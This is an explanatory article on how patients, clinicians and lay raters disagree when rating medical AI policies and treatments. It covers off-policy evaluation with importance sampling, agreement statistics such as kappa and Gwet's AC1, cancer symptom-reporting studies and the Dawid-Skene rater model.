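# Conflicting Human Feedback in the Evaluation of AI Policies: When Patients, Clinicians and Other Raters Disagree

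## Policies, returns and the people who rate them

Researchers and hospitals use AI systems to adjust treatments and answer patients' questions. One way to evaluate such a system is to ask people to rate it, but they may disagree. For example, patients may welcome a rule for setting a dose that their clinicians consider bad medicine. Neither group is obviously wrong, because patients know how the treatment felt and clinicians know things about its risks that patients may not.

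Patients' ratings can conflict with clinical guidelines even when no AI is involved. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) examined 47,695 patient-rated video visits for bronchitis or upper respiratory infections, for which antibiotics are never the right treatment. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription, 95.6% of those with some other prescription, and 92.4% of those with none. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as diagnosis and visit length, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. A clinician grading the same visits against the guidelines would mark the antibiotics down. Kambam and colleagues question whether this small gap in ratings is meaningful, since nearly everyone gave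 five stars. Patients also left about 30% of visits unrated.

Members of the public can disagree with doctors more sharply. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had posted on an online health forum, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to grade the answers. By the physicians' grades, 44% of the answers fell into a low-accuracy group. Lay participants, who did not see the grades, found these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers and reported a strong tendency to follow the advice. The model is now old, so the 44% figure is out of date.

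Lay people and physicians do not always disagree. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated several AI systems' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. For ChatGPT, lay people found the answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete harder to understand. For Gemini, physicians' accuracy scores rose with lay trust. Fifteen raters are too few to support firm conclusions, but the result is a reason to measure the conflict separately for each system.

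### The terms

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) defines a policy as a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns such rules from rewards. A rule that always gives the same drug at the same blood pressure is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The habits of a hospital's doctors are also a policy, even if nobody has written them down.

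An episode is one complete run of a policy, such as one patient's course of treatment. The policy may receive a reward at each step, and the return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Engineers usually write the reward as a formula. For a brain implant that treats Parkinson's disease, the formula might subtract points when a certain brain signal grows too strong and when the implant uses up its battery. The patient cares about other things as well. A human return is a person's rating of the whole episode, which takes the place of the programmed total. The term comes from Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, who assume that the rating arrives only once the episode is over. (In their own trial with implants, half of the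 human return was the patient's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other half came from tests of tremor and hand movement.)

A party is a group whose ratings the evaluator keeps separate, such as patients, clinicians or caregivers. The party value of a policy is the average human return that the party would give it. A third-party rating is one given by someone other than the person who underwent the episode. If the rater is trying to predict what the patient would say, rather than giving their own judgement, it is also a proxy rating. When a clinician gives a treatment 4 and the patient gives it 9, the clinician was badly wrong if her 4 was a proxy rating, but made no error if it was her own judgement.

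A party's average can also hide disagreement among its members. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health AI, one expert gave a score of 2 to 92% of the AI's responses when judging how well they kept proper boundaries. The same expert gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that a colleague had scored 4. An average over such experts doesn't reflect any one expert's judgment, and it would shift if a different expert joined the panel.

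### Who can rate, and what each rater can observe

Drug regulators have been considering who should report what for longer than AI researchers have. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that run clinical trials, distinguishes four sources of evidence about how a patient feels or functions. Patients report on their own functioning and on symptoms such as pain intensity or chest tightness. Clinicians report on signs and behaviours that take professional judgement to interpret. Observers, typically a parent or caregiver, see the patient in everyday life, which a clinician seldom does, and can report on events and behaviour when the patient cannot give a reliable account, as with a young child. The fourth source is a standardised task, such as a test of grip strength, which yields a measurement rather than an opinion.

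The FDA discourages proxy reports, which it defines as someone else reporting on the patient's experience "as if the reporter were the patient". When patients cannot speak for themselves, it recommends that an observer report visible behaviour instead. For example, a mother can report how often her child cries at night, but she can only guess how much pain the child feels.

Members of the public often rate AI systems because they are easy to recruit, although they are not among the FDA's sources. They see only what the evaluator shows them. The lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were given a question and an answer, but no examination findings or information about what happened to the patient afterwards.

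Treatment for Parkinson's disease shows why one rater's perspective may not be enough. Deep brain stimulation, which sends current into the brain through implanted electrodes, can slur a patient's speech. According to the trial protocol *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation*, this side effect may account for 1 point out of 132 on the standard motor examination that clinicians use. A patient who has to repeat himself to order a coffee would probably give it more weight. The protocol therefore has patients try both stimulation settings and name the one they prefer.

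Another trial, ADAPT-PD, tested a policy in the sense above by comparing constant stimulation with stimulation that adjusts itself automatically. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes the trial's main measure, which came from diaries that patients kept at home. They recorded the hours in which their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. The investigators also used standard rating scales, a questionnaire on preference and satisfaction, and a watch that tracked movement for six days. With this many measures, assessments of the same policy could easily conflict.

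Raters may also differ in what they compare a system with. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI-generated health information for people with type 2 diabetes, found that patients compared the information with having none, while physicians compared it with what is clinically adequate. The two groups did not rate the same outputs, so the study cannot quantify the gap between them.

### Judging a policy before anyone runs it

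Evaluators often want to know how people would rate a policy that no patient has yet experienced. Trying it out, as one would in most fields, can harm patients. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this is why most reinforcement learning in healthcare works from existing records. In intensive care, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) treats direct experiments with patients as infeasible.

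The records come from some other policy, usually whatever the clinicians were doing at the time. This is the logged policy. The policy that the evaluator wants to judge is the candidate policy, and off-policy evaluation means estimating the candidate's value from episodes recorded under the logged one. (The literature, for instance *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), speaks of a "behavioural policy" and a "target policy".)

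The basic tool is importance sampling. Take the simplest case, in which each episode contains one decision. The record holds N episodes, each with an action *a* and a rating *r*, and the estimate of the candidate's value is

V = (1/N) Σ [π_candidate(a) / π_logged(a)] × r

Here π_candidate(a) and π_logged(a) are the probabilities of the recorded action under the candidate and logged policies, and Σ is the sum over all N episodes. The fraction in brackets is the importance weight. Each recorded rating of an action counts for half if the candidate policy would choose that action half as often as the logged policy did, and counts three times if it would choose it three times as often.

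This works because an action appears in the record with a frequency of about π_logged(a). Multiplying by the weight replaces π_logged(a) with π_candidate(a), so each action gets the share that the candidate policy would have given it.

The cancelling fails if π_logged(a) is zero. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) state in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the logged policy must give a probability above zero to every action the evaluation needs. If doctors never gave a treatment, the record has no ratings of it to reweight. A probability close to zero also causes problems, because the rare action gets a very large weight and a few ratings then decide the result. Candidate policies that depart most from current practice are the most affected. For example, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that a policy that switches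 patients between treatments more often than doctors now do may partly violate the above-zero condition.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two treatments, L and H, and that patients and clinicians both rate every episode from 1 to 10. Patients give L a 5 and H a 9, while clinicians give L an 8 and H a 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone within a party agrees. The logged policy, A, gives L in 80% of episodes and H in 20%. The candidate policy, B, would give each treatment in 50%.

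The values of A need no reweighting, because A produced the record:

- Patients: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.0 + 1.8 = 5.8
- Clinicians: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 + 0.8 = 7.2

For B, the importance weight of L is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and that of H is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. In a record of 100 episodes, 80 with L and 20 with H, the formula gives:

- Patients: (80 × 0.625 × 5 + 20 × 2.5 × 9) / 100 = (250 + 450) / 100 = 7.0
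- Clinicians: (80 × 0.625 × 8 + 20 × 2.5 × 4) / 100 = (400 + 200) / 100 = 6.0

Patients would prefer B and clinicians would prefer A, and the evaluator has learned this without giving B to anyone.

The proportions in real records often differ from a policy's probabilities. By chance, policy A might have given H to 25 patients out of 100 instead of 20, which would not be unusual. The same formula would then put the patients' value of B at 7.97, almost a point too high, because each of the five extra episodes has a weight of 2.5. A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides the result by the average weight, which here lowers the estimate to 7.29. This introduces some bias, but it usually makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

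Longer episodes make the problem worse because the weights of successive decisions multiply, as in the formula that *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) applies to intensive-care records. With ten such decisions per episode, a patient who happened to receive H every time would have a weight of 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500, while one who received L every time would have a weight of about 0.009. A single patient's rating could therefore outweigh everyone else's.

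The example also assumes that A gave L to every patient with a probability of 80%. In practice, as Zhao notes, the sickest patients get different treatments, for reasons that the record captures only in part. Suppose half of the patients were mildly ill and received L 95% of the time, while the severely ill half received it 65% of the time. The overall figure is still 80%, but the correct weight for H is now 10 for a mildly ill patient and about 1.4 for a severely ill one. An evaluator who uses 2.5 for both will usually get a wrong answer if the two kinds of patient rate the treatments differently. Lee and colleagues prove that when a record merges patients whose weights differ, as it would here if the released data left out how ill each patient was, the value of the candidate policy can remain undetermined however many episodes there are.

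### The same average for opposite changes

An evaluator who wants a single score for each policy might take the plain average of the two parties:

| | Patients | Clinicians | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of treatment L | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Rating of treatment H | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Value of policy A | 5.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Value of policy B | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Both policies score 6.5, so by this measure it makes no difference which one the hospital uses, even though patients rate B 1.2 points higher than the other policy and clinicians rate it 1.2 points lower. Moving an episode from L to H raises the patients' rating by 4 points and lowers the clinicians' by 4, so any mixture of the two treatments averages 6.5, including a policy that gives everyone H. The numbers in this example are chosen to cancel exactly. Real ratings will rarely do so, but partial cancellation still hides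 part of the conflict.

Gao and colleagues designed their off-policy evaluation method for ratings given directly by the people who went through the episode. They wrote in 2023 that ratings from third parties, such as clinicians, may require "non-trivial adaptations" to handle cases such as conflicting signals from different sources.

The order of an evaluator's tasks matters. She first measures how far the parties' ratings differ, using the same episodes where possible. Then she looks for the cause, because if patients and clinicians merely read the scale differently, she needs a better questionnaire rather than a negotiation. Next, she decides what each party's rating counts for. Zhao wants developers to document "whose outcomes count", and that question is easier to answer honestly before anyone knows which policy the answer will favour. She then estimates each party's value for the candidate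 policy separately, because nobody can recover values of 7.0 and 6.0 from an average of 6.5. Finally, she decides whether to combine the values and by what rule, and reports any combined result alongside the separate values.

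## How much patients and clinicians disagree

Most of the data on how far patients and clinicians disagree come from cancer treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire about symptoms such as pain and nausea, and clinicians grade the same symptoms on a standard scale for side effects, from 0 (absent) to 5 (death). Both groups are reporting symptoms rather than rating an AI policy, but their reports show how differently two parties can describe the same episode. Researchers use several statistics to measure agreement, and the same data can appear to show near-perfect agreement or very little, depending on the statistic.

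### Statistics of agreement

Suppose that 100 patients and their clinicians each report whether the patient vomited in the past week:

| | Clinician: yes | Clinician: no |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: yes | 2 | 6 |
| Patient: no | 2 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of matching answers, (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%. Nearly all of it comes from patients who, according to both sides, did not vomit. Two people who filled in the forms at random, but answered "yes" just as rarely, would also match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

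κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when patients and clinicians always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the table, patients answered "yes" 8% of the time and clinicians 4%. If their answers were paired at random, both would be "yes" with probability 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032 and both "no" with probability 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.8832, so p_e is 0.8864. Since p_o is 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8864) / (1 − 0.8864), or about 0.30.

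Gwet's AC1 has the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently, as p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average rate of "yes" answers. Here q = 6%, so p_e = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

As a symptom becomes rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1, so a few mismatches are enough to lower kappa sharply. Gwet's estimate approaches 0, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. Both calculations are correct, but an evaluator usually learns more from the four counts. In this example, ten patients had vomiting reported by themselves or their clinician, but only two had it reported by both.

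*Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed PANTHER, a breast cancer trial that compared two chemotherapy schedules at 86 sites in Sweden, Germany and Austria. At the end of treatment on one schedule, neither the patient nor the clinician reported vomiting in 551 of 589 cases. Both reported it in 7, only the patient in 23 and only the clinician in 8. Raw agreement was about 95%, but kappa was 0.29. Gwet's AC1 for the same counts would be 0.94.

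When raters grade severity instead of answering "yes" or "no", researchers often use weighted versions of these coefficients, which give partial credit for ratings that are close. The weighted version of AC1 is AC2. With the common quadratic weights on a four-level scale, ratings one level apart get 89% of full credit, and ratings two levels apart get 56%.

### Symptoms during cancer treatment

In PANTHER, 1,566 patients had paired reports on six symptoms. Four smaller studies cover other cancers and treatments. *Discordance between clinician- and patient-reported outcomes during radiotherapy for brain metastases* (Dejonckheere, Layer and colleagues, 2026) reports on NeuroPRO, which followed 63 patients at a German university hospital and compared 32 symptoms and functions across 278 questionnaires. *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*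 (Ooki, Morita and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the Japanese QUACK trial, in which 129 patients with advanced colorectal cancer and their physicians reported on eight symptoms after four weeks of treatment.

The other two studies are French. In *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients* (Annakib, Di Méglio and colleagues, 2025), 39 patients on an immunotherapy drug and their clinicians graded the same symptoms without seeing each other's answers. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* (Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues, 2025) covers 122 patients in routine care at one hospital.

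| Study | What the researchers compared | Statistic | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filis and colleagues | Four levels of severity | Weighted kappa | Mucositis, 0.04 | Diarrhoea, 0.37 |
| Dejonckheere and colleagues | Grades of severity | Weighted AC2 | Worry, 0.30 | Vomiting, 0.96 |
| Ooki and colleagues | Any symptom or none | Kappa | Insomnia, −0.001 | Loss of appetite, 0.43 |
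| Annakib and colleagues | Severe symptom or not | Kappa | Numbness and tingling, −0.017 | Fatigue, 0.161 |
| Huynh-Dagher and colleagues | Grades of severity | Weighted kappa | Vomiting, 0.23 | Peripheral neuropathy, 0.43 |

(Filis and colleagues give a slightly narrower range in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.34.)

Vomiting has the highest agreement in NeuroPRO and the lowest in the French outpatient study. However, NeuroPRO measured agreement with AC2, and the French study used weighted kappa. Patients in the French study rarely reported serious vomiting, which lowers kappa but not AC2, so the difference doesn't show that NeuroPRO's German clinicians were better at noticing it. In PANTHER, which also used weighted kappa, the value for vomiting was between 0.26 and 0.34. A proper comparison would require computing the same statistic from each study's full table of answers.

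Like the numbers, the verbal labels are not comparable across studies. A kappa of 0.30 counts as "minimal" agreement on the scale Filis and colleagues use and as "fair" on the one Ooki and colleagues use. A kappa of 0.43 is "weak" on the first scale and "moderate" on the second.

Across the studies, patients usually report more symptoms, and worse ones, than their clinicians record. In NeuroPRO, patients' scores were higher on 27 of the 32 items. In QUACK, patients reported all eight symptoms more often than physicians did, and some of the gaps were large. Pain was reported by 63 of 127 patients, but physicians recorded it for 5. For insomnia the figures were 67 and 2 out of 128, and for shortness of breath 54 and 1 out of 127.

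In some cases, however, clinicians reported a symptom more often than patients did. Midway through the standard schedule in PANTHER, clinicians alone reported nausea for 182 patients, while 98 patients reported nausea that their clinician had not recorded. At the end of that schedule, clinicians alone reported pain for 178 patients, and patients alone reported it in 135 cases. Filis and colleagues write that clinicians overestimated symptoms in fewer than 5% of observations, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Huynh-Dagher and colleagues found a similar reversal for peripheral neuropathy, the nerve damage that causes numbness in the hands and feet. Clinicians graded it as moderate 52 times and patients 18 times. An evaluator therefore cannot correct clinicians' reports by adding a fixed amount to all of them.

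Agreement tends to be better on symptoms that can be counted or seen. In NeuroPRO, seizures (0.94) and nausea (0.92) ranked just below vomiting, while depression (0.39) and drowsiness (0.44) were near the bottom with worry. In QUACK, kappa was above 0.40 for loss of appetite, diarrhoea and nausea or vomiting, but close to zero for pain, fatigue, insomnia and shortness of breath. The order in PANTHER was roughly the same. Agreement there was lowest for mucositis, but the researchers had to match clinicians' grades for an inflamed mouth with patients' answers to a question about a dry mouth.

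The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In QUACK, it had the lowest raw agreement of any symptom, 40%, and physicians recorded no fatigue for 72 of the 115 patients who reported it. In NeuroPRO, patients' fatigue scores were on average only 0.13 of a grade higher than clinicians' scores. Many mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the two findings may conflict less than they appear to. NeuroPRO's clinicians also worked through every item in a structured interview, which may have improved agreement.

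Large gaps in the number of reports can correspond to modest differences in severity. Dejonckheere and colleagues had decided to count an average difference of more than one grade as clinically relevant. The largest difference they found was 1.00, for shortness of breath, followed by 0.76 for insomnia and 0.75 for depression. They warn that the patients' and clinicians' scales measure related but different things, so a grade on one does not correspond exactly to a grade on the other.

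It is unclear whether the gap grows during treatment. In PANTHER, clinicians graded a symptom lower than the patient did for a larger share of patients at the end of treatment than in the middle. This was true of every symptom except nausea and vomiting. For pain on the more intensive schedule, the share rose by 18 percentage points. In NeuroPRO, the gap stayed about the same.

### Severe symptoms

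Severe symptoms matter most to an evaluator because they can decide whether a treatment is acceptable at all. How often patients and clinicians disagree about them depends heavily on the denominator. Huynh-Dagher and colleagues examined 2,076 assessments of single symptoms and found that patients and clinicians disagreed about whether the symptom was severe in 27 of them, or 1.3%. But at least one side called the symptom severe in only 28 assessments, and in 27 of those the other side did not.

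Patients and clinicians each graded peripheral neuropathy as severe nine times, but never in the same assessment. It still had the highest kappa of the five symptoms in that study, because weighted kappa counts near misses anywhere on the scale as partial agreement.

The true level of disagreement in routine care may be higher. Huynh-Dagher and colleagues point out that they could only use pairs of forms on which both the patient and the clinician had answered at least one item, which excludes cases where one of them reported nothing. The five symptoms they studied also did not include pain or fatigue, on which patients and clinicians often differ.

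Severe symptoms and disagreements were both far more common in the bladder cancer study. Patients called their fatigue severe on 54 of 231 questionnaires (23.4%), and clinicians agreed on six of those (2.6% of all questionnaires). Clinicians never called fatigue severe when the patient had not. Patients reported severe constipation 47 times and clinicians once. Patients reported severe insomnia and severe joint pain on 22% of questionnaires each, and clinicians recorded no severe cases of either.

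Annakib and colleagues probably widened the gap by treating symptoms that the clinician had left blank as absent. The difference between the two scales probably widened it too, since a clinician's grade 4 means that the patient's life is in danger, while a patient's 4 means only "very severe". The 231 questionnaires came from just 39 people, so a few patients with persistent symptoms could account for many of the disagreements.

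Differences in scale cannot explain all of the disagreement, because physicians sometimes recorded no symptom at all. When QUACK patients said a symptom troubled them "quite a bit" or "very much", physicians graded it 0 in every case of insomnia and shortness of breath, 94% of cases of pain and 46% of cases of fatigue. They recorded every case of nausea or vomiting at that level.

### Disagreement and survival

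Ooki and colleagues also compared survival between the 28 patients who had disagreed with their physicians on more than half of the eight symptoms and the other patients. Two years after joining the trial, an estimated 46.5% of the 28 were alive, compared with 71.2% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, tumour type, later chemotherapy and general fitness, the 28 patients' risk of death was still 2.3 times as high as that of the others (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.71).

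Low agreement may be linked to shorter survival because sicker patients have more symptoms, rather than because physicians overlook them. Most disagreements in QUACK were symptoms that only the patient reported, so patients with many disagreements usually had many symptoms. Ooki and colleagues tested this explanation. Patients with many symptoms did have shorter survival, though not significantly so, and low agreement went with worse survival among patients with many symptoms and among those with few. That counts somewhat against the explanation, but the trial had recorded only 45 deaths, too few to separate the two effects with any confidence. Tumours responded to treatment equally well in both groups.

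### Ratings of AI systems

There is less evidence for AI systems, and in many studies patients and clinicians answer different questions. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models answer 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Six clinicians scored the replies for information quality and empathy, while 30 members of the public rated how satisfied they were with the replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lay raters gave the AI's replies 3.96 and the clinicians' original replies 3.05. The AI's replies were almost six times as long as the clinicians'.

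Kim and colleagues conclude that lay raters' satisfaction did not always match clinicians' scores, because lay raters were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, whereas clinicians scored those about endocrinology highest. The evidence is weak because lay satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since someone can be satisfied with a reply without thinking its information is good. The lay raters also had not written the messages, so they had no health problem of their own at stake.

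Other studies ask only one of the parties. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee in North Carolina, who rated replies to three invented messages on matters ranging from a repeat prescription to a possible cancer. Their satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for replies by GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, than for replies by physicians. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the researchers told them that an AI had written the reply than when they said a human had, regardless of who actually wrote it. No clinicians rated the replies, so the survey cannot measure a gap between the parties. But the results suggest that evaluators should tell both parties the same thing about who wrote an answer, because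 otherwise part of any gap may come from the label.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025, none of which was a randomised trial. In one, clinicians preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations. In another, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT's answers and neurologists'. The two studies used different questions, physicians and measures, so the difference in their results may not reflect a disagreement between clinicians and patients.

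*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) best allows a comparison between patients and clinicians among the studies in the review. The researchers collected 100 questions from a German website where patients can ask physicians for advice, and had GPT-4 answer them too. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and local practices and 15 physicians, each in their own specialty, rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. Both groups judged how empathetic each answer was and whether it would have helped.

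Patients and physicians agreed that the AI's answers were better overall. Patients rated the AI's answers 4.04 for usefulness and the website physicians' answers 2.98. The physicians who took part also rated the AI's answers higher for both usefulness and correctness (4.51 to 3.55 for correctness).

Patients and physicians disagreed about particular answers. For 16 of the AI's 100 answers, at least one physician flagged potential harm, for example because the advice might lead to too little treatment. Physicians rated these answers less useful than the rest (3.93 versus 4.59), but patients rated them as highly as the others. The physicians also disagreed among themselves, with only one of the three specialists seeing a danger in 15 of the 16 answers. Both groups' ratings would lead the hospital to the same choice between the AI and the website's physicians, but patients' ratings would not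 help it decide which of the AI's answers to hold back for checking.

In a more recent study, patients and experts seem to disagree about whether physicians or AI models give better answers. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. On one set of questions, experts gave the physicians' answers full marks. Patients gave the same answers 2.5 out of 5 for trust, and gave AI rewrites of them 4.5 or more.

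This result deserves little weight. Barone and colleagues describe the expert assessment as "simulated" in one place and as the work of a human panel in others. They call the panel small without giving its size, and the spread of many scores is what two raters would produce. The experts gave physicians' answers exactly 5.00, with no variation, on every criterion and both sets of questions. Another score has a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83, a combination that is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

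### Disagreement about which policy is better

Armbruster and colleagues' results show why an evaluator should separate two kinds of disagreement. Patients and clinicians may rate the same episode differently, or they may rank two policies differently. Only a difference in ranking can change which policy an evaluator should choose.

The evaluator finds out how a party ranks policies A and B by subtracting the party's value for A from its value for B. Suppose clinicians in the worked example gave treatment L a 2 and treatment H a 6, instead of 8 and 4, while patients still gave them 5 and 9. The parties would then differ by 3 points on every episode, and raw agreement would be zero. But clinicians would value policy A at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 and policy B at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0, an improvement of 1.2. Patients would value A at 5.8 and B at 7.0, also an improvement of 1.2. Both parties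 prefer B because the 3-point gap is the same for each policy and cancels in the subtraction.

Patients and clinicians can agree on most ratings and still rank two policies in opposite orders. If a candidate policy changes the treatment of only 5 patients in 100, they might give identical ratings for the other 95 and disagree about all 5. Raw agreement would be 95%, but all of the disagreement would be about the patients for whom the choice of policy matters.

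Few studies measure how much raters disagree about the ranking of treatments or policies. Most comparisons of patients' and clinicians' reports follow people on a single treatment or pool the treatments. The conflict between users and expert testers over OpenAI's GPT-4o is a rare example from AI. Disagreement about rankings could also be studied in PANTHER, which randomly assigned patients to two treatments and collected reports from both patients and clinicians. One treatment was a policy with explicit rules, in which patients received chemotherapy every two weeks and an algorithm set each dose according to the side effects they had suffered so far. The other patients received standard doses every three weeks.

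Filis and colleagues did not compare how the two parties would rank the schedules, but their counts make it possible. These are the shares of patients with any degree of three symptoms:

| Symptom | Reported by | Two-weekly, tailored doses | Three-weekly, standard doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucositis, mid-treatment | Patients | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| | Clinicians | 45.8% | 35.7% |
| Nausea, mid-treatment | Patients | 66.3% | 45.0% |
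| | Clinicians | 54.4% | 56.9% |
| Pain, end of treatment | Patients | 64.9% | 50.1% |
| | Clinicians | 51.3% | 56.3% |

Patients and clinicians agreed very poorly about mucositis in individual patients, with a kappa of 0.13 on one schedule and 0.09 on the other, but both found it more common on the two-weekly schedule, by a similar margin of 9 or 10 percentage points. Agreement about nausea was higher, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.22, yet patients reported much more nausea on the two-weekly schedule while clinicians recorded slightly less. Pain at the end of treatment shows the same pattern.

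Patients and clinicians agreed on which schedule was worse in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six symptoms at two points in time. One of the three exceptions was vomiting at mid-treatment. In all three, the difference clinicians reported is small enough to be due to chance, so the safest reading is that patients noticed a difference between the schedules that clinicians did not. The patients also knew which schedule they were on, which may have influenced their answers. A count of symptoms is not a human return, because nobody asked patients or clinicians to rate the whole course of treatment, including its chance of preventing the cancer from coming back.

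## Finding out why the ratings differ

In the worked example, moving from policy A to policy B raises the patients' value by 1.2 points and lowers the clinicians' by the same amount. How an evaluator should respond depends on why the two groups disagree. More ratings will average out careless errors, for example, but won't resolve a difference in what patients and clinicians care about.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
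|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same people rate the same episodes again | Ratings change although nothing else has | Average more ratings |
| Different use of the scale | Both parties rate a shared set of cases | One party's numbers are higher, lower or more spread out | Convert to a common scale |
| Different information | Each party sees what the other knew and rates again | The ratings move closer together | Inform both parties before they rate |
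| Different things being rated | Both parties rate comfort, safety and so on separately | The gap closes once the question names what to consider | Rewrite the question |
| Different values | Both parties say what they would give up for what | They accept different trades | Decide what each party's rating counts for |

Several causes can operate at once, so a positive result on one test is no reason to skip the others.

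### Random error

*Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyses ratings from anaesthetists who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery. One anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart. The forms stayed the same, so any change in those grades came from the anaesthetist.

Averaging reduces independent random errors. If a single rating is typically off by 2 points, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 2/√100 = 0.2 points. The typical error for policy B is 0.25 points, because the 20 ratings of treatment H have large importance weights. Errors this small could hardly produce changes of 1.2 points in opposite directions.

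Some researchers skip the repeated ratings and drop people who often disagree with everyone else. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on 123 people's ratings of harmful language and 207 people's answers to an opinion survey. Other checks had already identified the careless raters in both groups. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of careless raters, and on the survey they were never more accurate than removing nobody. Most careless raters answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. On a panel with many clinicians and few patients, such a filter would probably remove patients first.

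### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a more refined way to judge raters. It estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody can check the truth. The model assumes that every case has a hidden true state, such as "severe" or "not severe", and that every rater has an error table, which holds the probability of each rating for each true state. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the anaesthetists' grades. They estimated that when a patient truly belonged in class 1, the anaesthetist who graded three times chose class 1 with probability 0.86 and class 2 with probability 0.10.

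An evaluator who knew the true states could fill in the error tables by counting, and one who knew the tables could work out the probable true states. She knows neither, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Guess the true state of each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Using these guesses, count how common each state is and how often each rater gave each rating in each state.
3. Using the resulting tables, recalculate the probability of each state for each case.
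4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(state k | ratings) ∝ π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, r_j)

Here π_k is the share of cases in state k, r_j is the rating from rater j, and θ_j(k, r_j) is the probability, taken from that rater's table, that they give r_j when the true state is k. The symbol Π means the terms for all raters are multiplied together.

Suppose 30% of scans show severe disease. Two radiologists each report "severe" for 80% of severe cases and 10% of the others, while a trainee reports it for 60% of severe cases and 40% of the others. On one scan, the trainee and one radiologist report "severe" and the other radiologist does not. The product for "severe" is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0288, and for "not severe" it is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0252. The probability of severe disease is therefore 0.0288 / 0.0540, or 53%. When the algorithm returns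 to step 2, it counts this scan as 0.53 of a severe case and 0.47 of a non-severe one, whereas a majority vote would count it as fully severe.

The method suits questions with a right answer. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a version of it to an AI system that identifies which organ a tissue sample came from. The algorithm found the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, using only the system's repeated votes. A comparison with the true organs confirmed these errors.

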